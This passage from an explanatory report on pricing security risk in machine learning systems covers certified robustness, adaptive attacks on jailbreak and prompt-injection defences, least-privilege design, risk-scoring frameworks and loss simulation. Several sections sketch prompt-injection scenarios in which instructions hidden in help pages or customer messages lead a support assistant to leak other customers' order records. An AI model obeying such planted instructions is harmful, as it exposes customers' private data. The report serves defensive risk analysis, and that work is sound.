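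A common way to obtain such a guarantee is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. Altering the original image slightly also shifts the noisy copies slightly, so the two sets of copies still look much alike. A small alteration therefore can't overturn a large majority. If the winning answer's share of the votes is at least *p*, and the noise has a standard deviation of *σ*, the radius is

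*r* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With *σ* = 0.5 and a 90% share, *r* is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With a 99% share it is 1.16. The system estimates *p* from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee carries a small, known chance of error.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method gave a correct answer with a guaranteed radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images. That radius is tiny. An image consists of about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and the size of a change to it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to those numbers. A change of size 0.5 spread evenly across the image alters each number by about a third of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each of their numbers by 0.5 makes a change of size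 17, about 35 times the guaranteed radius.

The guarantee means only that the model's answer will stay the same, so the answer may still be wrong. It applies to one input at a time, so a firm can't calculate it in advance for images it hasn't seen. Protection against poisoning needs a different proof, such as one that assumes a limit on how many training examples an attacker can alter.

For our assistant, the main difficulty is choosing a radius. A proof might cover every message that differs from the original by three words, but an attacker can add a whole page of instructions. In FAIR's terms, a certificate reduces susceptibility to zero for attackers who stay within the radius but gives no guarantee against others. For example, a fraudster who learns that changes of less than $5 don't affect a detector's output can change a payment by $50.

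### Defences against attackers who adapt

Most defences come with test results instead of proofs. Typically, developers collect known attacks, run them against the protected model and report the share that succeeds. This measures protection against attackers who reuse known attacks unchanged. A real attacker can find out what a defence blocks and try something else.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using automated search and human effort to adapt their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. In the original evaluations, attackers' success rates had been close to zero for most of them.

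The 90% figure is also unsuitable for a loss calculation. The researchers put considerable resources into attacking each defence, and a thief who wants a few order histories may give up much sooner. They also counted an attack as a failure only after searching for a version that worked, so their success rate can be far higher than the share of single messages that work. The defences date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the study gives a strong reason to discount any success rate based on a fixed list of attacks, including those that vendors advertise.

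The two kinds of rate can differ widely even within one test. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, about 3% of attempts succeeded, but every model failed at least once. A provider could therefore truthfully advertise that its model resisted nearly every attack, even though people had broken it.

When the firm compares filters, it should therefore ask who tested each filter, whether the testers knew how it worked, and how many attempts they made for each success. ETSI recommends independent security testers with skills relevant to the AI system, but independence alone won't help if the testers only work through a fixed list of tests.

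### Why a success rate is not a risk reduction

Even an accurate success rate needs converting before the firm can use it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a filter stops 95% of attempts, so that *p* is 5%. One success may be enough for an attacker to take the records, and the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, in 20 attempts and 92% in 50.

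The firm also has to compare this with what would happen without the filter. As in the previous section's example, suppose the assistant alone follows 2% of hidden instructions. A filter that stops 95% of the instructions it would have followed cuts that rate to 0.1%. How much this reduces risk depends on how persistent the attacker is.

| Messages sent by one attacker | Chance of a leak without the filter | Chance of a leak with the filter | Reduction in risk |
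|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 50 | 64% | 4.9% | 92% |
| 200 | 98% | 18% | 82% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 37% |
| 5,000 | Nearly 100% | 99% | Under 1% |

If the firm expects one such attacker a year and a leak costs $500,000, the filter saves about $294,000 a year when the attacker sends 50 messages, but only about $3,400 when the attacker sends 5,000. At $8,000 a year, the filter would be worth buying only in the first case. A vendor's test can't show which case applies, because the number of messages depends on the attacker and on the firm's other defences.

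Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. If the filter blocks everything except one particular trick, an attacker who knows the trick succeeds on the first attempt, and repeated attempts don't help anyone else. The formula then overstates the benefit of repetition. If the attacker learns from each refusal, each attempt is more likely to succeed than the last, and the formula understates the risk.

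The firm can improve its odds by limiting the number of attempts. If it suspends an account after the third blocked message, an attacker facing the first filter, which stops 95% of all attempts, has a 14% chance of success per account instead of 64% over 20 attempts. The benefit shrinks if new accounts are free and easy to open, so the firm might require a past purchase before a customer can use the assistant. A cap on query rates, which ETSI gives as an example, works similarly and also slows model extraction.

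False alarms limit how strict the firm can make the filter. If the assistant receives 100,000 legitimate messages a year and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, it will block 1,000. If each one costs $5 in staff time, the filter's annual cost rises from $8,000 to $13,000. A stricter setting would stop more attacks but also turn away more customers. Published success rates often come without the matching false-alarm rates.

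### Limiting the damage when the model is fooled

The firm can also assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and limit the damage they can do. If the assistant can reach only 100 customer records instead of 10,000, the cost of a leak falls from $500,000 to about $5,000, plus any fixed cost of investigation. This limit saves far more than the filter does against the attacker who sends 5,000 messages.

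Limits on which records a model can access have to be enforced outside the model. An instruction such as "show customers only their own orders" is just more text to the model, so a hidden instruction can override it. The firm should instead write ordinary software that takes the customer's identity from the login and returns only that customer's orders. If the assistant is tricked into requesting someone else's records, the software won't return them. Both NIST and ETSI recommend this kind of least privilege, which can be implemented with existing techniques.

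Limiting each session to one customer's orders reduces how much a single attack can expose, but data can still leak one customer at a time. If an attacker plants a document with malicious instructions among the firm's help pages, the assistant may read it during thousands of conversations. In each one, it could follow the instructions and send out that customer's orders. The firm therefore also has to control where the assistant can send information.

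Leung and colleagues describe a system as exploitable through prompt injection when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three stops data from escaping this way. Our assistant needs order records to be useful and has to read what customers write, so the firm's best option is to remove outside communication. The assistant could still answer the logged-in customer on the screen, but it couldn't send emails or load web addresses.

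Some systems need all three abilities, such as an assistant that reads email and has to book meetings based on messages from strangers. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for these systems called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts facts from it, such as a date, but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before every action. An instruction hidden in an email can still corrupt the date, but it can't add a step to the plan.

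This security makes the system somewhat less useful. It completed 77% of a standard set of tasks for AI agents, compared with 84% for a system without the design. Somebody also has to write the rules, and a rule that allows too much leaves a gap in the protection. The design doesn't guarantee that the extracted facts are true either, so a dishonest sender could still cause a meeting to be scheduled at the wrong time.

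A company can test such limits much more reliably than it can test a filter. A tester can bypass the model, request another customer's records directly from the order software, and check whether the software blocks the request. The result should be the same every time, and rewording the request won't change it. The company still wouldn't know how often attackers will try, and nobody has measured how much these designs reduce losses across many companies. But it could set a hard limit on how many records one session can expose, which would give it at least one dependable number for its loss calculation.

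Access limits help less when the model's decision is the target. A fraud detector that approves a doctored payment causes a loss without accessing any private data. The bank can limit the loss from each mistake by sending payments above $500 to a human reviewer. An attacker who finds a reliable way past the detector could still make a thousand payments of $499, so the bank would also need a limit on the total amount.

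## Can a system's risk be scored from its design?

A firm with no loss history still knows which model its support assistant runs on, who can send it text, which records it can reach and which controls are in place. Researchers have developed several ways to turn this information into a risk score, and a firm can use most of them on the day a system launches.

Security teams already do something similar for ordinary software. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10, and attack graphs map the routes an intruder could take through a network. *Attacks on ML Systems* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) sets out to adapt risk analysis to machine learning, and describes the existing methods, built for business software and networks, as "no longer very suitable". NIST's project page *Modeling and Security Analysis of Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2016, last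 updated April 2026) explains that older methods miss some of the causes and effects that ML introduces. For example, an ordinary tool treats a file that an intruder can alter as a problem for the server that stores it. If the file contains training data, altering it can also change the decisions of a model running elsewhere.

### Rating the controls

*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) scores how well an organisation protects its models. Its "evaluation factors" cover the data, the model, the environment it runs in and general security controls. Each factor has fixed weights from 0 to 5 for how much it contributes to confidentiality, integrity and availability, with separate weights for preventing incidents and responding to them.

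The organisation then values each asset from 1 to 100, rates how much each factor matters to that asset from 0 to 5, and scores how well it has implemented the factor from 0 to 1. An asset's protection score is

protection score = sum of (relative weight of each factor × its implementation score)

In the paper's example, two factors protect the confidentiality of one asset. Secure data storage has a weight of 2 and a relevance of 2, for a product of 4. Robust model training has a weight of 4 and a relevance of 5, for a product of 20. Storage gets 4/24 (0.17) of the total weight and training gets 20/24 (0.83). If the firm had fully implemented secure storage but only half implemented robust training, its score would be 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.5 = 0.58. The firm can also vary one implementation score at a time to find the control that would raise the total most, and compare the gain with that control's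 cost.

Dividing by the total weight can hide a missing control. Another asset in the example depends only on secure storage, so storage gets all the weight, even for protecting availability, where its fixed weight is only 1 out of 5. Fully implementing secure storage would then earn a perfect score. An organisation could raise its score in the same way by removing a neglected factor from the list, although Breier and colleagues allow this only if the factor doesn't apply and the reasons are documented.

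The formulas also leave out attackers' motives, skills and equipment, although the paper recommends studying them. A bank and a flower shop with the same controls would therefore get the same score, even though more criminals probably target the bank. The score is better understood as a measure of protection than of risk. The only demonstration uses three invented factors and four invented assets.

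### Asking experts to compare attacks

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) gives much more weight to the attacker. For the study, eight experts in security and adversarial ML compared the attributes of attacks two at a time. For example, they judged whether an attacker would find it harder to obtain data resembling the training set or to manipulate what a sensor records, and rated the difference on a nine-level scale.

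People find pairwise comparisons easier than ranking dozens of attributes, but their answers can be contradictory. For instance, they may rate A harder than B, B harder than C, and C harder than A. Bitton's group measured this and asked experts to revise answers that were too inconsistent. The group then averaged the experts' weights and used them to calculate a severity score for each type of attack. Breier's group had also considered pairwise comparison, but left it out because it might require too many answers from each organisation. Bitton's group avoided that problem by asking the experts once and using the same weights for every organisation.

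The experts' agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They gave the most weight to what an attacker needs to have or know, and less to the attack's impact and success rate. Evasion attacks that need only the model's final answers therefore ranked among the most severe. Poisoning scored fairly low because the attacker needs write access to the training data. The organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed had worried most about poisoning. Both views could be right, since a damaging attack can also be difficult.

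The eight experts agreed strongly, but their weights could still be wrong or go out of date. Writing to a company's training data was hard in 2021 and often still is, but any customer can add text to the documents that our support assistant reads. If the firm applied the 2021 weights to those documents, it would underestimate one of the easiest ways to attack the assistant.

### Following the attacker's route

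A severity score rates each attack separately, but intruders often combine several weaknesses. An attack graph shows which steps lead to which others, including where a step requires several conditions at once and where more than one route leads to the same goal.

Suppose an attacker wants our assistant to look up other customers' orders. One route is to take over an employee's account (a 30% chance), use it to edit a help page that the assistant reads (50%), and have the assistant obey an instruction hidden there (40%). The other is to open a customer account and get a message to the assistant (90%), then have it obey an instruction in that message despite the filter (10%). If the steps and routes are independent,

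help-page route = 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6%

message route = 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%

at least one succeeds = 1 − (0.94 × 0.91) ≈ 14%

The firm can afford either a second login step for employees, which would halve the chance of an account takeover, or a better filter, which would halve the chance that the assistant obeys a customer's hidden instruction. The firm is least sure of the 10% chance that the assistant obeys, because it depends on how the model responds to wording that nobody has tried yet.

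| Chance that the assistant obeys a hidden instruction in a message | At least one route succeeds | Reduction from the login step | Reduction from the better filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9% | 2.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 10% | 14% | 2.7 points | 4.2 points |
| 30% | 31% | 2.2 points | 12.7 points |

The filter is the better choice if the true success rate of attacks is above about 6.7%; otherwise the login step is. Testing may not show which side of 6.7% the true rate is on. If 10 out of 100 test attacks succeeded, the 95% range for the true rate would run from about 5% to 18%.

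The assumption that the steps are independent can matter even more. An attacker skilled enough to take over an employee's account is probably better than average at the later steps. If the same attackers succeed at every step, the help-page route's chance of success could be as high as 30%, five times the estimate. Whether the two routes are independent of each other matters much less, because if the 6% and 9% are right, the chance that at least one route succeeds must be between 9% and 15%.

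The map is more dependable than its numbers. Both routes end with the assistant looking up other people's orders, so software that returns only the logged-in customer's orders would block both. The firm could work this out without knowing any of the five probabilities. It would still need to have found all the important routes, because a route missing from the map could bypass the block.

Bitton and colleagues extended an open-source tool called MulVAL, which builds such maps automatically from network scans, databases of known flaws and a set of rules. Under one of the original rules, an attacker can run code on a server if they can reach a program on it over the network and that program has a suitable flaw. The extension adds rules for ML. A rule for one kind of poisoning has ten conditions, including that the attacker can write to the training data and that the company regularly retrains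 the model on it.

The researchers tried the extended tool on an invented company network, where it found two routes to fooling a model. An outsider could query the model repeatedly until an altered input got through, or break into the web server, exploit a database flaw and poison the training data. The tool multiplies the chance of completing each route by a score for its impact:

evasion route = 0.6 × 0.33 ≈ 0.2

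poisoning route = 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.1

It therefore recommends dealing with evasion first, even though poisoning would do more damage. But the values 0.71, 0.61 and 0.35 are weights from an older version of CVSS for how complicated a flaw is to exploit, not measured success rates.

The paper's general formula also contradicts this example. The formula assigns 0.35 to attacks that perform well and 0.71 to those that perform badly, but the example gives the poorly performing poisoning attack 0.35. The example makes more sense, so the formula is probably misprinted. If the firm followed the formula, both routes would score about 0.20 and the scores would no longer support the recommendation.

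Bitton's group argues that attack graphs are very accurate because they account for how flaws interact and what each attack requires on a particular network. This is a good reason to prefer a graph to a list of separate flaws, but it doesn't make the graph's probabilities accurate. Even accurate probabilities would give only what FAIR calls susceptibility, the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. The firm would still have to estimate how often attackers try.

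### Borrowing success rates from research

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, replace some of these assumed probabilities with published results. Somebody who knows the system fills in a questionnaire about its design, its defences and the harm that different failures would cause. The answers describe one type of attacker at a time, such as a customer or an employee, and a language model rewrites the questions to suit the system. For each type of attack, the framework then calculates

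risk score = 10 × feasibility × success rate × impact

The questionnaire determines each attack's feasibility score. For example, an attack that requires full access to the model scores zero if the attacker sees only the model's final decisions. This helps address the gap that Grosse and colleagues found between attack research and real systems.

The success rate comes from a collection of academic papers. FRAME searches for tests of the same attack on a similar system and, if it finds none, uses looser matches and gives them less weight. ChatGPT extracted the data, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy of 0.8. Because 56% of the papers concern computer vision, a firm with an image classifier will probably get closer matches than one with a support assistant.

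Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six real systems, including an email security filter and a program that ranks product reviews on a shopping site. For the review program, the top threat, with a score of 5.98 out of 10, was a customer who submits many versions of a review and watches which ones rise in the ranking. The people who filled in the questionnaires agreed with the top threats for all six systems, and three experts rated the accuracy of the rankings 9 out of 10 on average.

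This is the most realistic test of the methods described so far, but it is a lenient one. The experts saw FRAME's rankings before judging them and gave a joint verdict after discussion. Agreeing with a sensible list is easier than producing the same list independently. The experts also did not attack the systems or compare the scores with past incidents as part of their judgements.

The framework also rescales feasibility so that the easiest attack on a system gets the top value, however hard that attack is. This works for ranking attacks on one system, but makes it risky to compare scores between a well-defended system and a weak one.

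FRAME's treatment of defences has a more serious flaw. To show the effect of retraining a model to resist an attack, FRAME multiplies the original score, which already includes a success rate, by the attack's success rate after retraining. For the review program, the rate after retraining was 30%, so the score fell from 5.98 to 1.80. Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time and retraining makes no difference. The formula would still multiply the score by 0.6, lowering it by 40%. Multiplying the score by the ratio of the new success rate to the old one would fix this.

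### Scores from incident counts

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, start with incidents instead of experiments. They sorted more than 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database into 29 groups, covering attacks such as prompt injection as well as discrimination, misinformation and other failures. Each group gets a likelihood from 0 to 5, according to how its incident count ranks against the others, and an impact from 1 to 5. The severity formula, with the values used in the paper, is

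severity = 1 − e^(−3 × likelihood × impact / 25)

Severity makes up 35% of the final score. The other 65% comes from five ratings of the system's setting, such as how much regulation applies and how exposed it is to the public. For a general-purpose assistant, these five ratings add 0.4375 to the score of every risk:

CORTEX score = 0.4375 + 0.35 × severity

Prompt injection has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 4, so its severity is 0.909 and its score is 0.756, which counts as "high". The abuse of feedback loops has a likelihood of 0 and still scores 0.438. Since severity can't exceed 0.95, every risk to such an assistant scores between 0.438 and 0.770. The "critical" band starts at 0.85 and the "minimal" band ends at 0.30, so none of these risks can be rated critical or minimal, whatever the evidence.

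The researchers also varied the inputs at random to show how uncertain the scores are. In nine out of ten simulations, prompt injection scored no more than 0.771, barely above its original 0.756. The range is narrow mainly because they varied likelihood and impact by no more than 10%, and the other ratings by similarly small amounts. They had no evidence that anyone knows the likelihood of prompt injection to within 10%.

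Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that the incident databases suffer from underreporting and bias, and that the impact ratings rely heavily on expert judgement. Organisations can choose their own weights, so a hospital and a games company can reflect different priorities, but two firms with identical systems can also get different scores. The group suggests linking CORTEX to FAIR so that it could express risk in money.

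### Extending CVSS to AI agents

OWASP takes the opposite approach and keeps CVSS, the scoring system that security teams already use. Its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System starts with a flaw's CVSS score and adds ten factors that can make the flaw more dangerous in an AI agent. It then adjusts the result for the level of threat and any mitigations. In March, Huang (2026) announced version 0.8, which appears to be the latest, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

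The focus on agents is timely, since OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language model applications moved excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs) from sixth place to third (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems*). Developers may eventually share a scale for jailbreaks as well. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to grade them by the capabilities they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use.

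OWASP warns users of its method about the difference between ordinal and interval scales. An ordinal scale gives only an order, so a flaw rated 8 is worse than one rated 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. The result of arithmetic on such ratings can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose one flaw is medium for both likelihood and impact, and another is low for likelihood and high for impact. If low, medium and high are 1, 2 and 3, the first flaw scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the second 1 × 3 = 3. If high is 5 instead, the second flaw scores 5 and ranks above the first. The experts' opinions haven't changed, and both sets of numbers put low, medium and high in the right order.

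### Testing whether a score works

A score can help the firm decide which part of the assistant to test first, or which of two similar weaknesses to fix. But the firm can't use it to decide whether an $8,000 filter is worth buying, because the score doesn't measure how much the firm expects to lose. Even if the filter cut both the score and expected losses by 70%, it would save $3,500 a year for a firm that expects to lose $5,000 a year, and $35,000 for one that expects to lose $50,000.

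Ranking systems by score requires less evidence than using the score to predict losses, but somebody still has to check the ranking. None of the experiments or worked examples in the four research papers followed scored systems to see whether those with higher scores suffered more attacks. The most direct test would be to score many systems, leave the scores unchanged, and count the losses over the following year.

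Testing whether a score predicts losses would require a large sample. Suppose 1% of systems suffer a loss each year, and a good score divides them into a riskier half with a 1.5% rate and a safer half with a 0.5% rate. Researchers would need about 3,100 systems to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if every firm reported its losses. They would also need to compare the score with a simpler measure, such as the number of records a system can reach, because a complicated score is only worth using if it predicts losses better than the simpler measure does.

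Researchers could begin a smaller test now by using FRAME to rank five attacks on a system, then giving skilled testers equal time to attempt each one without telling them the ranking. For a fair comparison, the ranking would use only the part of the score that predicts success and leave out impact. A random ranking of five attacks has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the testers' results exactly, so even a few systems would provide useful evidence. The test would show whether a score based on a questionnaire and old papers can identify the attacks that work, but not how often criminals attempt each one.

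## Can simulation and expert judgement stand in for loss data?

To decide whether a control is worth its price, a firm needs the probability of an attack and its cost in money rather than a risk score. Researchers have tried to estimate both by simulating losses from attacks on ML systems. Where records of past attacks are missing, they ask experts, or sometimes language models, for estimates.

### Simulating losses from attacks on models

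In *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks*, Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues (2026) estimate the annual loss expectancy of a ransomware attack on an ML system at about $1.6 million. Their framework takes the likelihood of an attack and a range for its impact, then runs a Monte Carlo simulation of many imaginary years, as in the earlier database example. They also applied it to evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks.

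Ransomware is the easiest of these to estimate. Criminals have been encrypting company files for years, and a server that holds a model is much like any other, so an analyst can borrow figures for ransoms and downtime from ordinary incidents. Evasion and poisoning have so little loss history that the analyst will mostly have to rely on judgement. If the true chance of an attack is 2% a year and the analyst enters 10%, the expected loss comes out five times too high. Simulating more years makes that result more stable but doesn't correct the error.

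An average of $1.6 million also gives little idea of how much a company could lose in a bad year. The table shows two companies with the same average, assuming for simplicity that every attack on a given company costs the same.

| | Frequent, smaller attacks | Rare, larger attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Cost of each attack | $2 million | $20 million |
| Annual loss expectancy | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
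| Years without a loss | 45% | 92% |
| Chance of losing $10 million or more in a year | 0.14% | 7.7% |

A company with $10 million in reserve would almost certainly survive the first pattern of losses, but the second would bankrupt it about once in 13 years. Malik and colleagues found that losses could have a heavy upper tail, so a company that set aside only the average loss could be badly short of money.

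The size of the tail depends heavily on the curve the analyst chooses. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) uses FAIR to simulate the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts 10,000 times. The average annual loss was $92.6 million and the 95th percentile was $122 million, only about a third higher. In the earlier database example, the 95th percentile for a single breach was nearly four times the average. The MGM simulation used a PERT curve, which an analyst draws from a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, so no simulated cost can exceed the maximum. The simulated annual losses had a standard deviation of $16.9 million, so at most about 3% of the simulated years can have been free of losses. The result therefore looks more like the cost of one such attack than a forecast for a typical year.

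Analysts can also leave out part of the cost when they simplify an estimate. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) proposes using FAIR for attacks on ML and for invented answers. Value at risk is the loss that a firm has only a small chance, such as 5%, of exceeding. To keep the calculation simple, the paper's version includes only lost productivity, fines and judgments. If our firm's support assistant leaked customer records, the estimate would omit the cost of investigators and notification letters, and the business lost when customers left.

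### A list of threats to simulate

Before running a simulation, an analyst has to decide which attacks to include. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) lists 53 threats in nine groups and links each group to types of loss, such as lost confidentiality or legal costs. The analyst picks the relevant threats, turns each into a scenario, and estimates its frequency and cost from expert judgement and past data. The analyst then runs a simulation to estimate how much money to hold in reserve.

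A common list makes it less likely that the firm will forget a threat, but this one contains no loss figures, and some of its groups overlap. Model extraction appears in two of them. Prompt injection is listed under "misuse" and leaks of personal data under "privacy", but an attacker who uses prompt injection to leak personal data causes only one loss. If the firm simulated this as two separate losses, each with a 5% chance a year and a cost of $500,000, it would expect to lose $50,000 a year instead of $25,000.

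Huwyler tested the list on 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025, and every incident fitted into one of the groups. This shows that the groups are broad, but it doesn't show that they help to predict losses. Misuse accounted for 81 of the incidents (61%), but that group mixes prompt injection with deepfakes and disinformation.

### Splitting an attack into steps

SaferAI, a research organisation, has developed a more systematic way to fill the gaps. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, begin by choosing scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. Their categories for cyber attacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep those that are realistic, common in the past or likely to change with AI. For each scenario they then calculate

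expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is usually the hardest part to estimate, so one approach splits it into the steps an attacker has to complete and links them in a Bayesian network, a chart of which events make others more or less likely.

Suppose an attacker has to plant a document among our firm's help pages and then get the assistant to obey an instruction hidden in it. Half of all attackers are skilled and have a 60% chance at each step, and the other half have a 10% chance. The average is 35% for each step. If the firm multiplied the averages, it would put the chance of completing both at 0.35 × 0.35 = 12%. The correct figure is

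0.5 × (0.6 × 0.6) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 18.5%

The simple multiplication gives too low a figure because most attackers who complete the first step are skilled. A network can represent this by connecting both steps to the attacker's skill. Alternatively, the firm can ask its experts how likely the second step is once the first has succeeded. The right answer is 53%, and 0.35 × 0.53 gives 18.5% again. Murray and colleagues ask for conditional estimates like this one.

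They also leave some things out to keep the work manageable. Their networks don't account for routes nobody thought of. They also assume that the number of attackers doesn't depend on the chance of success, although an easy and profitable attack should attract more criminals. They expect their method to underestimate total risk where a few extreme losses dominate, and recommend modelling those losses separately.

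### Nine scenarios of AI-aided attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In all nine, attackers use AI as a tool rather than target it.

For each scenario, the researchers first used past incidents and published statistics to estimate the damage without AI. They then estimated how much AI would add, using two tests of hacking ability. Cybench consists of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Experts imagined a model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty, and estimated how it would change each factor. They repeated this for several levels of difficulty, so that anyone could convert a new model's test score into an estimate of risk.

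The researchers approached 43 cyber-security experts, and nine took part. The experts estimated a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. Each made 50 estimates, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their differences in a workshop and revised their answers. According to SaferAI's article *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, estimating one scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. The researchers used a language model to estimate the other eight scenarios.

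The results suggested that the best AI of October 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and that a model able to solve every task would increase it much further. Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the originals.

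Narrower ranges can lower the average even if the most likely value stays the same. A PERT curve has an average of

(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6

If the damage ranges from zero to $10 million and is most likely $1 million, the average is $2.3 million. If an estimator keeps $1 million as the most likely value but narrows the range to between $500,000 and $2 million, the average drops to $1.1 million. Risk appears to have halved, but the estimator may only have overlooked the worst cases.

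Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They assumed defenders would not improve, and they haven't compared the models with real incidents. The October 2025 results are also out of date. At that time, the best agents solved 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks, but newer models have broken into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network.

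### Language models as estimators

The researchers had the language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts with different backgrounds, such as a specialist in simulated attacks, and averaged the answers. On the small-business scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, were up to 70% lower than theirs.

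These gaps multiply, so an estimator that was 70% too low on each of attackers, attempts and damage would put total risk at 2.7% of the correct figure (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The actual gap in total risk was smaller, but the human experts' estimate of the increase due to AI was sometimes more than ten times the language model's. Nobody knows which was closer to the truth. The model also sometimes predicted less damage from an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense because that AI could solve all the easier ones too.

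In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested language models on questions with known answers. They showed panels of five invented experts the success rates of various AI agents on three security benchmarks and asked them to estimate one hidden result. The two most advanced models in the study had average errors of between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the estimates on two of the benchmarks became useless, so the estimates depended on the evidence supplied.

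Predicting a test result is much easier than predicting how often somebody will rob our firm through its assistant, because the panel saw similar agents' scores on the same test, while the firm has no list of similar companies' losses. The result is a good reason to let language models estimate test results, but a weak reason to trust their estimates of the number of attackers, where they disagreed most with people.

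Giving one model several personas is also a poor substitute for asking different experts. In the first round of one comparison, answers differed by 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model and by 4.8 points between models using the same persona. After the panel saw a summary of its answers, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. If five personas on the same model agree, they may therefore provide little more than one opinion, and the firm would learn more by asking several models.

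The greatest advantage of language models may be that researchers can easily question them again. In the ransomware study, the models' estimates of the average ransom were well below the human experts'. The briefing had listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz found that most of the simulated panellists had multiplied the two to get $165,000, although the question was meant to cover only victims who paid. Clearer wording removed most of the gap. People make such mistakes too, but reassembling a human panel to look for them costs more and takes longer.

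### What carries over to attacks on ML systems

The scenarios are relevant to our firm in one respect, since AI that helps criminals attack databases can also help them attack assistants. If such AI doubled the number of attackers and nothing else changed, the firm's expected loss would double. But the firm can't copy the estimates, because they are for damage from other kinds of attack and include the losses of all victims.

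The method of splitting an attack into steps carries over well. *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2024) similarly applies formal risk analysis to systems that contain AI, with automated driving as its example. Our firm would need to replace most of the inputs.

| Input | Ransomware attack aided by AI | Attack on the support assistant |
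|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Past ransomware attacks and ransom payments | Very few recorded losses |
| Steps | Breaking in, moving through the network, encrypting files | Getting text to the assistant, having it obey, getting records out |
| Capability test | How well AI can hack | How often this assistant obeys hidden instructions |
| Damage | Ransom and lost business | Cost per record and number of records within reach |

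The firm can attack its own assistant and measure how often it follows the malicious instructions, whereas SaferAI's experts had to guess how a score on security puzzles would translate into real break-ins. The number of serious attempts a year is much harder to estimate, because it depends on criminals' choices. Experts on ransomware could at least start from past attacks, but experts on the assistant would have almost nothing to start from.

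### Three experts and two averages

Suppose the firm asks three experts for the yearly chance of a $500,000 leak through the assistant, and they answer 1%, 5% and 20%. The firm is considering a control that costs $30,000 a year and, we assume for simplicity, removes the risk completely. The control is worth buying if the chance of a leak is above 6%.

| How the firm combines the answers | Chance of a leak | Expected annual loss | Value of the control after its cost |
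|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: (1 + 5 + 20) / 3 | 8.7% | $43,000 | $13,000 |
| Median: the middle answer | 5% | $25,000 | −$5,000 |
| Geometric mean: ∛(1 × 5 × 20) | 4.6% | $23,000 | −$7,000 |

With the same estimates, the firm would buy the control if it used the arithmetic mean and reject it if it used either of the others. Murray and colleagues use the arithmetic mean for their language models. With human experts, they pick one expert at random for each simulated outcome, which has the same effect on an average. Lorenz and Fritz use the mean for single values and the median for skewed quantities.

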